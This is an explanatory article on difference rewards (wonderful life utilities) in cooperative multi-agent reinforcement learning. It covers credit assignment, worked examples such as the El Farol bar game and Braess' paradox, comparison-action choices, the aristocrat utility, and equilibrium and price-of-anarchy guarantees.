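# Difference rewards (wonderful life utilities) in multi-agent learning

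## Background: many learners, one team score

A difference reward is a reward signal for a learning program that works as part of a team. It is used in cooperative multi-agent learning, where several programs, called agents, act in one environment at the same time. Each agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, and a designer judges the result by a single number for the whole team, the world utility G. G might be the traffic a network carries in an hour, or the scientific value of the data that a group of planetary rovers sends back. The designer chooses the reward each agent learns from, but not the agent's actions, and must find a reward that, given to each agent separately, leads the team to a high G.

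Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, so it has to explore by sometimes trying actions that do not look best to find out what reward they bring. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used very simple learners. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each available action. After every round, it moved the estimate for the action it had just taken slightly towards the reward it had just received. It then chose its next action at random, with better odds for actions with higher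 estimates, and the randomness decreased as training went on. Most current agents use a neural network instead of a list of estimates, but they still act, receive a reward and adjust.

When a single agent is learning, a change in reward is fairly good evidence about the action that came before it, but in a team of fifty the change may be due to another agent's action. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the credit assignment problem as the task of identifying what each agent's own action contributed to the reward of the whole team.

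### Paying everyone the team score

The obvious choice is to give every agent G itself as its reward. This is the shared reward, and older papers call the arrangement a "team game". If the other agents' actions stay the same, an action that raises an agent's reward also raises G, because the two are the same number. A reward with this property is called "aligned".

An agent has trouble telling how its own actions affect the team score, G, when many other agents affect it too. Suppose one agent has two actions, one of which adds a point to G, while each of 100 other agents, still exploring, pushes G up or down by about a point at random. The pushes partly cancel, but the total still varies by about ten points from round to round. To tell its better action from its worse one with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors), the agent has to try each about 800 times. With ten other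 agents, about 80 tries of each would be enough. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in their survey *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe this as a problem of signal and noise. As the team grows, the other agents' actions swamp the effect of any one agent's, and the agent learns badly or not at all. They also object that somebody has to compute G centrally and broadcast it to everyone.

Better learners have not removed the problem, because a single team reward still does not determine how much of it each agent earned. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, trained modern neural-network agents on two versions of a food-gathering game. The shared reward led to cooperation in both, but it also adds variance to the learning signal. That variance grows with the number of agents, so learning can be slow in large teams. *COSAC* (2026)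 describes the same difficulty in chains of language models that act one after another and receive one reward at the end.

### Paying each agent for its own result

The other obvious choice is to reward each agent for its own local result, such as the packets its router delivered or the fruit it picked. This selfish reward is easy to learn from because it depends mostly on the agent's own actions, but it leaves out the agent's effect on the others.

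*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates the fault with a road network in which building a new road makes every driver worse off. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each driver's delay is ten units for every driver on it, and a long stretch, where the delay is 50 units plus one for every driver on it. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. When three drivers take each route, each driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83 units.

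A short link opens that lets a driver use both narrow stretches and skip both long ones. The link takes ten units plus one for every driver on it. A driver who switches to it from the first route has a total of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which saves two units. The two drivers left on that route save one unit each because their long stretch is emptier, but the three on the second route each lose ten because their narrow stretch now carries a fourth car. The switch therefore raises the combined total for all six drivers by 26 units. Other drivers then have reason to switch too, until two are on each of the three possible paths. Everyone's total is then 92, and no single driver can do better by switching. The new link has left every driver worse off, which is known as Braess' paradox. A router that always sends its packets by the path that is best for them can produce the same result.

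Defining G as the sum of the agents' selfish rewards does not solve the problem either. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic without any controls. Any change that shortened every driver's journey would raise the total, but nothing leads the drivers to make such a change, because each one picks a route separately. Selfish choices help the team when a change by one agent alone moves its own reward and G in the same direction, and in this example it often does not.

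The same fault is called the tragedy of the commons when agents deplete a shared resource. A pasture or fishery collapses because each user gains all of what it takes but bears only a fraction of the damage. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) moved the study of such commons from abstract game theory to agents that learn independently by trial and error in a simulated world. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows how the collapse happens. Its agents earn one point per apple, apples grow back faster where more are left on the patch, and a patch picked bare never recovers. The researchers trained a single agent first and then added others one at a time. The orchard survived in all five training runs with two to four agents, but the harvest collapsed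 with five to seven because each agent's share of the future loss had become too small to outweigh the immediate gain from picking an apple.

How long the damage lasts seems to depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a similar apple game with two standard algorithms. Under deep Q-learning, which keeps relearning from stored experience, the agents over-harvested at first and later began to hold back, as Perolat and colleagues had found. Under proximal policy optimisation, which learns only from recent experience, the agents over-harvested and never recovered under any settings the researchers tried. Caftory and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that once every agent is greedy, recent experience contains only greedy behaviour to learn from.

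Economists call a closely related problem moral hazard in teams. A worker skips effort that would benefit the team more than it burdens the worker, because the worker bears the whole burden and gets only a share of the benefit. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, put language models in this position. A model could keep a local payoff, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a hidden hazard in a teammate's case. In one version, the teammates followed a script so that paying the fee always made the team succeed, and Malenfant independently varied the fee and the model's private share of that success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above, although paying was worthwhile for the team in both cases. Other models followed the payoff less closely. Among the decisions where paying left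 the model worse off, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% and its Fable 5 in 98%, even though both ranked the payoffs correctly every time. The models did not learn from the payoffs during the test, so the result bears on incentives more than on training.

A natural compromise is to blend the two rewards. Willis and colleagues let each of seven apple-picking agents keep a fixed fraction of its own points and divided the rest equally among the others. When each agent kept 33%, the average total harvest was 295 apples; at 29% it was 540. Moving closer to an equal split, which is equivalent to a shared reward, brought no further gain. In a separate test with agents that had so far only trained alone, the 29% blend did better than the fully shared reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that the remaining self-interest makes credit assignment easier and discourages "lazy" agents, which collect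 the team's reward without contributing. But they had to search for the right blend, and it was different (25%) in a second game, about keeping a river clean. A blend also keeps some of the faults of both rewards, because every agent still receives considerable noise from its teammates and still counts its own apples for more than theirs.

### Where the difference reward came from

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer took another route at NASA Ames in the late 1990s, in a research programme they named "collective intelligence". They had in mind systems with many parts and little central control, such as fleets of communication satellites, groups of exploration vehicles, data networks and chemical plants. Researchers usually study what overall behaviour follows from given local rules in such systems. Wolpert and Tumer instead started from the overall behaviour they wanted and asked what each part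 should try to achieve. They also saw an advantage over economists and regulators, because the designer of an artificial agent writes its whole reward. People already have preferences, and a law or a toll can only add to these. They may also hide what they want, which is why economists need devices such as auctions that draw out honest answers.

Their answer was to reward each agent with the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had taken some fixed alternative action, or none, while everyone else acted as they did. In the road network, the alternative could be staying on the old route. The first driver onto the new link then receives minus 26, whereas the selfish reward gave plus two. The amount subtracted does not depend on what the agent actually did, so the reward ranks the agent's actions in the same order as G. Much of the other agents' noise appears in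 both scores and cancels.

Wolpert and Tumer called this the wonderful life utility, after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man what his town would have been like if he had never been born. "Difference reward" is a later name.

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) explains the two demands on a good reward by comparing the team to a company. G is the company's bottom line, the agents are its employees, and the rewards are their pay packages. Stock options align employees with the company because they gain when it does. But employees also need to see how their work changes their pay, and in a large company hardly anyone can see their own effect on the share price. Wolpert and Tumer say this is why options usually work better in small companies than in large ones. They give no data for this claim, so it is better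 read as an illustration of the shared reward's weakness than as evidence for it. They call the second demand "learnability", meaning how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own action compared with the actions of others.

A quarter of a century later, difference rewards are one method among several. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) observes that most current methods keep the shared reward and rely on the learning algorithm to work out each agent's contribution, for instance by training a network to split a prediction of the team's reward into one part per agent. A difference reward isolates each agent's contribution in the reward itself, before learning starts. Computing it requires finding out what the team's reward would have been if the agent had been absent or had acted differently. *Look Back* (2026), which still uses difference rewards as a point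 of comparison for newer methods, counts 1 + K evaluations of the reward per episode for a team of K agents, one for what happened and one more for each agent.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Proofs apply most widely because they can cover any G and any number of agents. They can show that a reward is aligned, or that it is less noisy than the shared reward, but not how fast a particular learning algorithm will improve. They also hold only if their assumptions do. The most fragile assumption is that the other agents' actions stay fixed while one agent's action changes.

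Researchers can study how agents learn in small games and simulated packet networks. The team score G takes little computation there, so they can give identical learners different rewards and attribute any difference in results to the reward. Wolpert, Tumer and their colleagues ran many of the early experiments, on problems they chose. Simulated robots and air traffic are harder tests because an action can have consequences long afterwards. A good result on these is stronger evidence of practical use, though it still depends on how faithful the simulator is.

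With neural-network learners, the question becomes whether a prediction of the counterfactual team score can replace the exact value. Success is then harder to interpret because the reward, the predictor and the learning algorithm all contribute to it. The newest evidence comes from teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, pairs a "Thinker" model with a "Solver" model and credits the Thinker with the difference between the pair's score and the score the Solver gets alone. Such experiments can show whether difference rewards also work for agents that communicate in text, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and holding the other agents' actions fixed no longer has an obvious meaning.

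## How the difference reward is constructed

The simplest case is a game that lasts one step. Each of n agents picks one action, all at the same time, the world utility G turns the n actions into a score, and the round ends. The difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ(a) = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here a is the joint action, the list of what all n agents did, and G(a) is the team's score for it. The symbol a₋ᵢ stands for the same list without agent i's action, and cᵢ is the comparison action that replaces it. So G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) is the score the team would have had if agent i had done cᵢ and the other agents had acted the same.

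To compute agent i's difference reward, a program records the joint action, replaces agent i's entry with cᵢ, applies G to the altered joint action, and subtracts the result from the value of G for the original. It then restores agent i's entry and moves on to the next agent.

The round is not replayed, so the other agents cannot react to the change. Wolpert and colleagues call the substitution "a purely mathematical operation" because the altered list need not describe anything the system could have produced. A designer who has the full record and knows G can make the substitution without knowing how the others would have behaved if the agent had been absent.

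The designer may choose almost any cᵢ, as long as it does not depend on the action the agent actually took. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that this independence keeps the reward aligned with G. If the designer instead compared each action with the next one in the agent's list of actions, the agent could earn a high reward by picking a mediocre action listed just before a terrible one. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies the same rule to language models, requiring that the team's score without a model not depend on what that model wrote in the current attempt.

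### The bar game

Wolpert and Tumer tested many of their early ideas on a game about choosing a night to go out. They adapted it from the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, in which people decide whether to visit a bar that is no fun when it is crowded. In the version that Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, describe, 60 players each choose one of the seven nights of the week, and nobody can stay at home. A night with y guests is worth

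φ(y) = y · exp(−y/3)

and G is the sum of φ over the seven nights. One way to read the formula is that each guest enjoys the evening by exp(−y/3), a number that falls as the room fills, and that there are y guests to count. A nearly empty night scores badly only because few people are there to enjoy it. The best attendance is three.

A natural selfish reward is an equal share of the night's value, φ(y)/y = exp(−y/3), which Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) call "uniform division" in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*. The difference reward here compares the player's choice with staying at home. Removing a player changes attendance only on the night that player chose, so the other six nights cancel and the reward is φ(y) − φ(y − 1), where y includes the player.

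| Guests on the night | Value of the night | Equal share | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.717 | +0.717 |
| 2 | 1.027 | 0.513 | +0.310 |
| 3 | 1.104 | 0.368 | +0.077 |
| 4 | 1.054 | 0.264 | −0.049 |
| 6 | 0.812 | 0.135 | −0.132 |
| 8 | 0.556 | 0.069 | −0.123 |
| 9 | 0.448 | 0.050 | −0.108 |
| 10 | 0.357 | 0.036 | −0.091 |
| 42 | 0.00003 | 0.0000008 | −0.00001 |

With six guests, each player's enjoyment is 0.1353. If one of them had stayed at home, the other five would have had 0.1889 each, so that player's presence lowers their combined enjoyment by 0.2677. The difference reward is the player's own enjoyment minus this loss, 0.1353 − 0.2677 = −0.1324. The equal share, which is also 0.1353, makes the player's attendance look like a small success because it leaves out the loss to the others, and it is never negative, however full the bar is. Economists call making people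 bear the costs they impose on others "endogenizing externalities", and Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that a difference reward with an absent agent is closely related to it.

Players who receive equal shares do best on the emptiest night, so they move from fuller nights to emptier ones until nobody can gain by moving. This happens with nine players on each of four nights and eight on each of the other three, because a player who left a nine-player night for an eight-player night would bring it up to nine. The resulting G is 4 × 0.448 + 3 × 0.556, or about 3.46.

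The best arrangement puts three players on each of six nights and the remaining 42 on the seventh. Each of the six nights adds 1.104 to G and the crowded seventh adds almost nothing, so G is about 6.62.

Under the difference reward, no player in this arrangement has a reason to move. A player on a good night receives +0.077, and would receive −0.049 as the fourth player on another good night or roughly zero in the crowd. A player in the crowd receives −0.00001, and would receive −0.049 by moving to a good night. With equal shares, players in the crowd would immediately have a reason to move, because each receives less than a millionth and could receive 0.264 on a good night, even though the move would lower G by 0.049.

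The even spread is not stable under the difference reward. A player on an eight-guest night receives −0.123, but would receive −0.091 by moving to a night that already has nine guests. The move raises G by 0.032, because an extra guest does the most harm as the seventh and less after that, when the night is already worth little. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer ran a larger version of the game with 168 players and a best attendance of six per night. A typical run ended with six players on each of six nights and 132 on the last.

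Having 42 people attend on one evening is a strange ideal for a bar. It is the ideal here because G measures total enjoyment, regardless of how evenly it is shared, and nobody has the option of staying home. A designer who dislikes this result has to change G, because the difference reward only divides up the credit for whatever G measures.

### Choosing the comparison action

Staying at home is one comparison action among many. Wolpert and Tumer write a player's choice as a list of seven numbers, with a 1 for the night attended and a 0 for each of the others. Replacing that list with a fixed one is what they call "clamping", and Wolpert and Tumer compared three replacements:

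- The null action is seven zeros, so the player is absent.
- The all-ones action puts the player in the bar every night of the week.
- The average action is one-seventh on every night, as if a seventh of a guest turned up each evening.

No player could take any of these actions, since each has to choose exactly one night. They can still serve as comparison actions because they are only used in a calculation, and the formula for φ also works for fractional numbers of guests, such as 3⅐.

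Replacing the player's action with the all-ones action leaves attendance on their own night unchanged and adds one to every other night. With the average action, attendance falls by six-sevenths on the player's own night and rises by one-seventh on each of the others. For example, when one player attends a good night in the best arrangement, the other 59 are spread with two on that night, three on each of five other nights and 42 on the remaining night.

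| | Stay with the two | Join a night with three | Join the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| World utility G | 6.622 | 6.496 | 6.545 |
| Difference reward, null action | +0.077 | −0.049 | 0.000 |
| Difference reward, all-ones action | +0.246 | +0.120 | +0.169 |
| Difference reward, average action | +0.061 | −0.065 | −0.016 |
| Equal share | 0.368 | 0.264 | 0.000 |

Each difference reward is the row for G minus a constant: 6.545 for the null action, 6.376 for the all-ones action and 6.561 for the average action. The gaps between columns are therefore the same in all four rows, and staying beats joining another good night by 0.126 whichever comparison action the designer picks. The equal share gives a different order, with the crowd as the worst choice, although the worst choice for the team is to become the fourth guest on a good night.

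All three versions rank a player's actions identically while the other 59 players keep the same nights, because the subtracted number is then constant. The choice of version matters when the others change their nights. Both scores then change, and the comparison action determines how much of that change cancels. Wolpert and Tumer's theory favours the average action for this reason, and that action did best in their experiments.

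The theory strictly requires each agent to use the average of its own recent actions. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer simplified this by giving every player the same uniform average. This was a reasonable guess at first because the players began by choosing at random, but Wolpert and Tumer expected it to become less accurate as individual players settled on particular nights.

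An implementer can get the null action wrong, because a list of zeros does not always mean that the agent is absent. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, simulates people who each choose three out of four music formats, and the program stores each choice as the one format left out. A list of zeros then means that the person uses all four formats. To take a person out of the market, the researchers needed a separate comparison action in which that person chose no format.

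In other tasks, it is unclear which action should count as the null action. In *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, Huang (2026) trained simulated cars that drive in a group, where each car's action is a steering angle of up to 45 degrees left or right. Steering straight ahead has consequences of its own and may mean hitting an obstacle. Removing the car would measure the effect of its presence rather than of its steering. Huang objects that choosing a comparison action by hand requires detailed knowledge of the task and has to be repeated for every new task. His method draws the comparison action at random from the actions the agents have stored during training, so it changes as their behavior changes.

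Huang found that a single sampled action worked better than averaging over several. This is only weak evidence against Wolpert and Tumer's case for the average action, because Huang's scores come from a neural network, whose predictions may be inaccurate for actions the cars have rarely tried, while Wolpert and Tumer had the exact formula.

### The aristocrat utility

The average action gives a score to one fictional action. A designer can instead score every action the agent could really have taken and then average the scores. The result is the aristocrat utility:

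AUᵢ(a) = G(a) − Σ p(b) · G(a₋ᵢ, b)

The sum runs over every action b open to agent i, and p(b) is the probability that the agent picks b. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, say that the name loosely reflects the comparison between what an agent did and what it does on average. Under certain approximations, this reward is the easiest difference reward to learn from.

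Take the same player as in the table above and suppose it is equally likely to choose any of the seven nights. G is 6.622 if the player stays, 6.496 if it joins any of the five other good nights and 6.545 if it joins the crowd, so the average is 6.521. Subtracting this average gives aristocrat utilities of +0.101, −0.025 and +0.024 respectively. With the average action, the amount subtracted from the same scores was 6.561. Wolpert and Tumer treat the average action as an approximation to the aristocrat utility. The two would agree exactly if the score of the average action equalled the average of the scores, but it generally does not for a curved function such as φ.

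The aristocrat utility has a self-consistency problem because rewarding a player with it changes the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose the player learns from these rewards and now picks its good night 90% of the time, with the other six nights equally likely. The average rises to 6.610, and the reward for staying is now only 0.012, although every player has acted as before. If the designer keeps using the old probabilities, the player's reward is no longer its aristocrat utility. Updating them changes the reward, which changes the player's behaviour and makes the probabilities out of date again.

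This can mislead a learner that stores an estimate of the reward for each action, as the players in the bar game do. Suppose the player last joined the crowd early on, when that earned +0.024. Its stored estimate for the crowd is now twice what it receives for staying, so the crowd looks like the better choice, even though joining it now would earn −0.065.

Wolpert and Tumer usually avoided the problem by using a fixed comparison action, so that the subtracted score does not depend on the agent's own probabilities. When Wolpert and colleagues used a version of the aristocrat utility in their search algorithm, they treated all actions as equally likely throughout and replaced the average of the scores with the score of the average action. The result was therefore close to a difference reward with the average action as the comparison action.

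Foerster and colleagues found a way to keep the average up to date. Their learners use a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of storing an estimate for each action. After a round, the learner makes the action it took more likely in proportion to the reward it received. Adding the same amount to the reward for every action doesn't change the average adjustment, because the probabilities must sum to one, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The subtracted average can therefore change from round to round without biasing the learner. Foerster and colleagues apply this to scores predicted by a neural network rather than to G itself.

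### What the designer needs to know

In the bar game, the choice of comparison action also determines how much information a player needs. With the null action, a player has to know the formula for φ and the attendance on its own night. The all-ones action requires attendance on the six other nights, and the average action requires attendance on all seven. The aristocrat utility requires all seven plus the player's own probabilities. The shared reward also requires all seven, unless somebody computes G centrally and announces it.

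So the null action, although noisier than the average action, has a practical advantage where agents cannot easily communicate. Because G is a sum of separate values for each night, an agent can compute its reward from the attendance on its own night. If the value of one night depended on attendance on the others, removing an agent would affect several terms of the sum, and attendance on its own night would no longer be enough to compute the reward.

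Outside such games, agents seldom have this information. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) point out in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* that an agent rarely knows the situation and actions of all the others, and that even an agent that did would usually not know the formula for G.

Colby and colleagues' solution needs only the value of G, announced to everyone after each round. In the bar game, each player keeps a list of seven numbers, one per night, and moves the number for the night it attended towards the announced G. Its estimated difference reward is G minus the number it has stored for some default night. The exact calculation would cancel the other players' choices in the current round, but subtracting the stored number does not, because that number reflects what they did in earlier rounds. Colby and colleagues expect the estimates to become less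 noisy as the other players settle into regular behaviour. Early in training, when everyone is exploring, the method probably removes little of the noise.

If a simulator produces the score, the designer can also rerun it without the agent's action. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a simulator built for this purpose. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads at random over a 64-by-64 grid. To compute an agent's reward for a step, the program deletes the water or firebreak that the agent has just placed and lets the fire spread again from the same moment. Both runs use the same random draw so that the agent doesn't receive credit or blame for differences caused by chance.

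The comparison action in this simulator removes the agent's water but leaves its movement unchanged. The program also does not recheck which actions the rules would have allowed the other agents. For example, aircraft may not drop water next to a ground crew, so a crew can block a useful drop by standing in the wrong place. The crew's reward for that step does not include this loss, because removing its water does not move the crew. Unlike the reward in the bar game, this reward is never negative.

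The simulator also shows a limit of removing one agent at a time. If two agents treat the same cell in the same way, both receive zero, since removing either one alone would leave the cell wet. In tasks that reward the team only when several agents act together, an agent that is ready to help but has no partner yet also receives zero, because the team's score is the same without it. Moghaddasi describes a variant for such tasks, D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the score changes.

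Replay requires one extra simulation per agent at every step and a simulator that can return exactly to any earlier moment. Moghaddasi's program has to restore the fire, the agents' positions, water supplies and timers, and the state of the random number generator. A team working on a real fire cannot return to an earlier moment, so its designer would need a formula for G or an estimate of it.

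## Proofs about alignment: which outcomes the agents settle on

A difference reward is aligned with G because the number it subtracts is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose agent i is choosing between two actions, x and y, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The gap between its two possible rewards is

Dᵢ(a₋ᵢ, x) − Dᵢ(a₋ᵢ, y) = [G(a₋ᵢ, x) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)] − [G(a₋ᵢ, y) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)]

= G(a₋ᵢ, x) − G(a₋ᵢ, y)

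The score with the comparison action cancels. Whatever the agent gains or loses by switching, the team gains or loses the same amount.

The proof works for any G and any number of agents. Wolpert and colleagues state the general result that G minus any function of the other agents' actions is aligned. The shared reward is the case where that function is zero. The aristocrat utility also has this form, as long as the probabilities in its average stay fixed during the comparison.

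Wolpert and Tumer require only that an aligned reward rise and fall with G, so twice G or the cube of G would also qualify. A difference reward is more strictly aligned, because when one agent alone changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as G.

### Where the agents stop

A Nash equilibrium is a joint action in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action. Under a difference reward, an agent can raise its reward exactly when it can raise G, so the equilibria are the joint actions in which no agent can raise G by acting alone. Every joint action with the highest possible G is therefore an equilibrium, including the best arrangement in the bar game.

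A game is an exact potential game if there is a single function of the joint action, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. The two lines of algebra above show that G is an exact potential when agents receive difference rewards.

Agents with difference rewards are guaranteed to be able to reach an equilibrium. If they take turns, and each one switches actions only when it gains by switching, G rises with every switch. There are finitely many joint actions, so G cannot rise forever, and the agents stop at an equilibrium. Many games have no such guarantee. For example, if one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them can always gain by turning their coin over.

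Taking turns matters because the proof holds the other agents' actions fixed. Suppose two security cameras both watch the same room while an equally important room goes unwatched. Each camera's reward would rise if it alone switched rooms. If both switch at once, they leave the first room unwatched and G is no higher than before. They could keep switching together indefinitely.

### The same equilibria as the shared reward

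The shared reward also makes G an exact potential, since every agent's reward is G. The shared and difference rewards therefore have the same best replies and equilibria. Konda, Chandan and colleagues use this fact to simplify their proofs in *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024). They replace a reward based on the whole system with a difference reward, which ranks each agent's actions identically but depends only on the resources that agent uses.

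For an idealised learner, even the path to equilibrium is the same. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, consider games whose rewards differ only by a term outside the agent's control. These games produce identical behaviour under the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time model of learning in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its expected reward exceeds the agent's current average. Subtracting 100 from the reward of every action also lowers the average by 100, so the probabilities change as before.

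This idealised learner always knows the expected reward of each of its actions, so it gains nothing from a difference reward. Any advantage over the shared reward must therefore come from learning or from information. Real agents learn from noisy samples of the rewards for the actions they try, and they may be able to compute a difference reward without knowing all of G. Wolpert and Tumer recognised in their work on routing that they could not choose between the two rewards on alignment alone and needed a further criterion.

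### An equilibrium with about half the best score

Agents can reach an equilibrium that is not the best one. Konda and colleagues give a small example of a coverage problem, in which a resource counts once however many agents cover it. We can think of the agents as two cameras and the resources as three rooms. Room A is worth 1, B is worth 1.1 and C is worth 0.1. Camera 1 can watch A or B, and camera 2 can watch B or C. The comparison action is to switch the camera off.

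| Camera 1 | Camera 2 | G | Difference reward, camera 1 | Difference reward, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| B | C | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| A | C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | B | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

If camera 1 chooses first, it takes B, the most valuable room. Camera 2 would add nothing by watching B as well, so it takes C. The team scores 1.2, although 2.1 is possible. If either camera now moves alone, G falls to 1.1 and that camera's reward falls too. The score can improve only if both cameras move together. If B is barely more valuable than A and C is almost worthless, the score at this equilibrium is about half the best score. The shared reward has the same equilibrium.

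### How bad an equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy measures this loss. It is the score at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible score, so 1 is ideal and 0.5 means the agents may settle on an outcome with half the best possible score. (Studies of costs usually divide the worst equilibrium's cost by the lowest possible cost, so higher numbers are worse.) A designer usually wants a figure that holds for a whole class of problems, before knowing which actions or resources the agents will have.

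The best-known guarantee applies when G has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra agent adds less the more agents are already at work. Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that, under this condition, equilibria in a broad class of games reach at least half the best score. Piliouras and colleagues point out that in the basic version of Vetta's games, each player's reward is its wonderful life utility. *Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013) applied the 50% guarantee to the design of rewards for artificial agents. In that literature, a difference reward that compares G with and without the agent is called the agent's "marginal contribution".

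The proof adds a hypothetical second team to the first. The first team stays at its equilibrium, while each member of the second carries out one agent's part in the best possible plan.

1. Extra agents never lower G, so the two teams together score at least as much as the best plan alone.
2. Now add the second team one member at a time. Because of diminishing returns, the member playing agent i's part adds no more than agent i would add by playing that part itself, with the rest of the first team in place. That amount is the difference reward agent i would receive by switching. At an equilibrium, it cannot exceed the reward agent i already has. The second team therefore adds at most the sum of the first team's difference rewards.
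3. This sum is at most the first team's G. If the first team had assembled one agent at a time, the increases would have added up to G. Each agent would have added at least its difference reward, which measures what it adds when everyone else is already there.

The best score is therefore at most twice the score at the equilibrium. For the cameras, the difference rewards at the poor equilibrium sum to 1.2, so the best score can be at most 2.4, and it is in fact 2.1. The guarantee also holds for the shared reward and every other choice of comparison action, because they all have the same equilibria.

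The conditions are essential, and the bar game violates them because a fourth guest lowers the value of a night. Tasks that need several agents at once violate them more severely. If two robots must lift a crate together and both are idle, neither can raise G by starting alone, so both staying idle is an equilibrium with a score of zero.

The guarantee can be better than half when returns diminish slowly. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, derive its exact value for problems in which agents choose among resources and the value of a resource depends on how many agents use it. Let w(j) be a resource's value with j agents, as a multiple of its value with one. For at most n agents, the price of anarchy under difference rewards is

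1 / (1 + M), where M is the largest value over j of min(j, n − j) · [2w(j) − w(j − 1) − w(j + 1)] / w(j)

The term in square brackets is the amount the j-th agent adds minus the amount the next agent adds. If every agent adds the same amount, this term is zero and every equilibrium is optimal. In a coverage problem, the first agent adds everything and the second adds nothing, so M is 1 and the guarantee is one half.

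Paccagnan and Marden applied the formula to vehicles that each hit their target with probability p. It then simplifies to 1/(1 + p), which gives a guarantee of 0.556 when p is 0.8. They also generated 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles and eleven targets, and found the worst equilibrium of each by exhaustive search. The lowest score under difference rewards was 0.715 of the best possible. Equilibria in random problems are evidently better than the worst case, though each vehicle had only two options.

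### Rewards with a better worst case

A designer can improve on the 50% guarantee by giving up alignment. Martin Gairing designed a reward for coverage problems that guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and proved that no reward can guarantee more. *Tractable Mechanisms for Computing Near-Optimal Utility Functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) describes this result and extends it to other problems with diminishing returns. The extended guarantee is 1 − c/e, where c runs from 0 for constant returns to 1 when an extra agent can add nothing. This matches the best that any fast centralised algorithm can guarantee, assuming the conjecture that P differs from NP.

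The rewards differ in what they pay agents who duplicate each other's work. For a resource worth 1, and with no limit on the size of the team, each agent receives:

| Agents on the resource | Difference reward | Equal share | Gairing's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.254 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
| Guaranteed share of the best G | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.632 |

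Rewarding duplication lets the cameras leave the suboptimal equilibrium. Camera 2 now gets 0.46 for joining camera 1 in room B, more than the 0.1 it gets in room C, so it moves. This lowers G from 1.2 to 1.1, but it also cuts camera 1's reward to 0.46. Camera 1 then moves to room A, where it gets 1, and G rises to 2.1.

The same reward for duplication can also lead agents away from the best outcome. Suppose camera 2 can watch only a room worth 1, and camera 1 can watch either that room or another worth 0.3. The best plan covers both rooms and scores 1.3. Under Gairing's reward, camera 1 gets 0.418 for duplicating camera 2's work and only 0.3 for covering the second room, so it duplicates and G is 1. Any reward that gives something for duplication has this problem if the alternative is worth little enough. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) works out the full trade-off, showing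 that a reward can keep the best outcome an equilibrium in every coverage problem only if its worst-case guarantee is no higher than half. Difference rewards reach that limit while keeping the best outcome an equilibrium.

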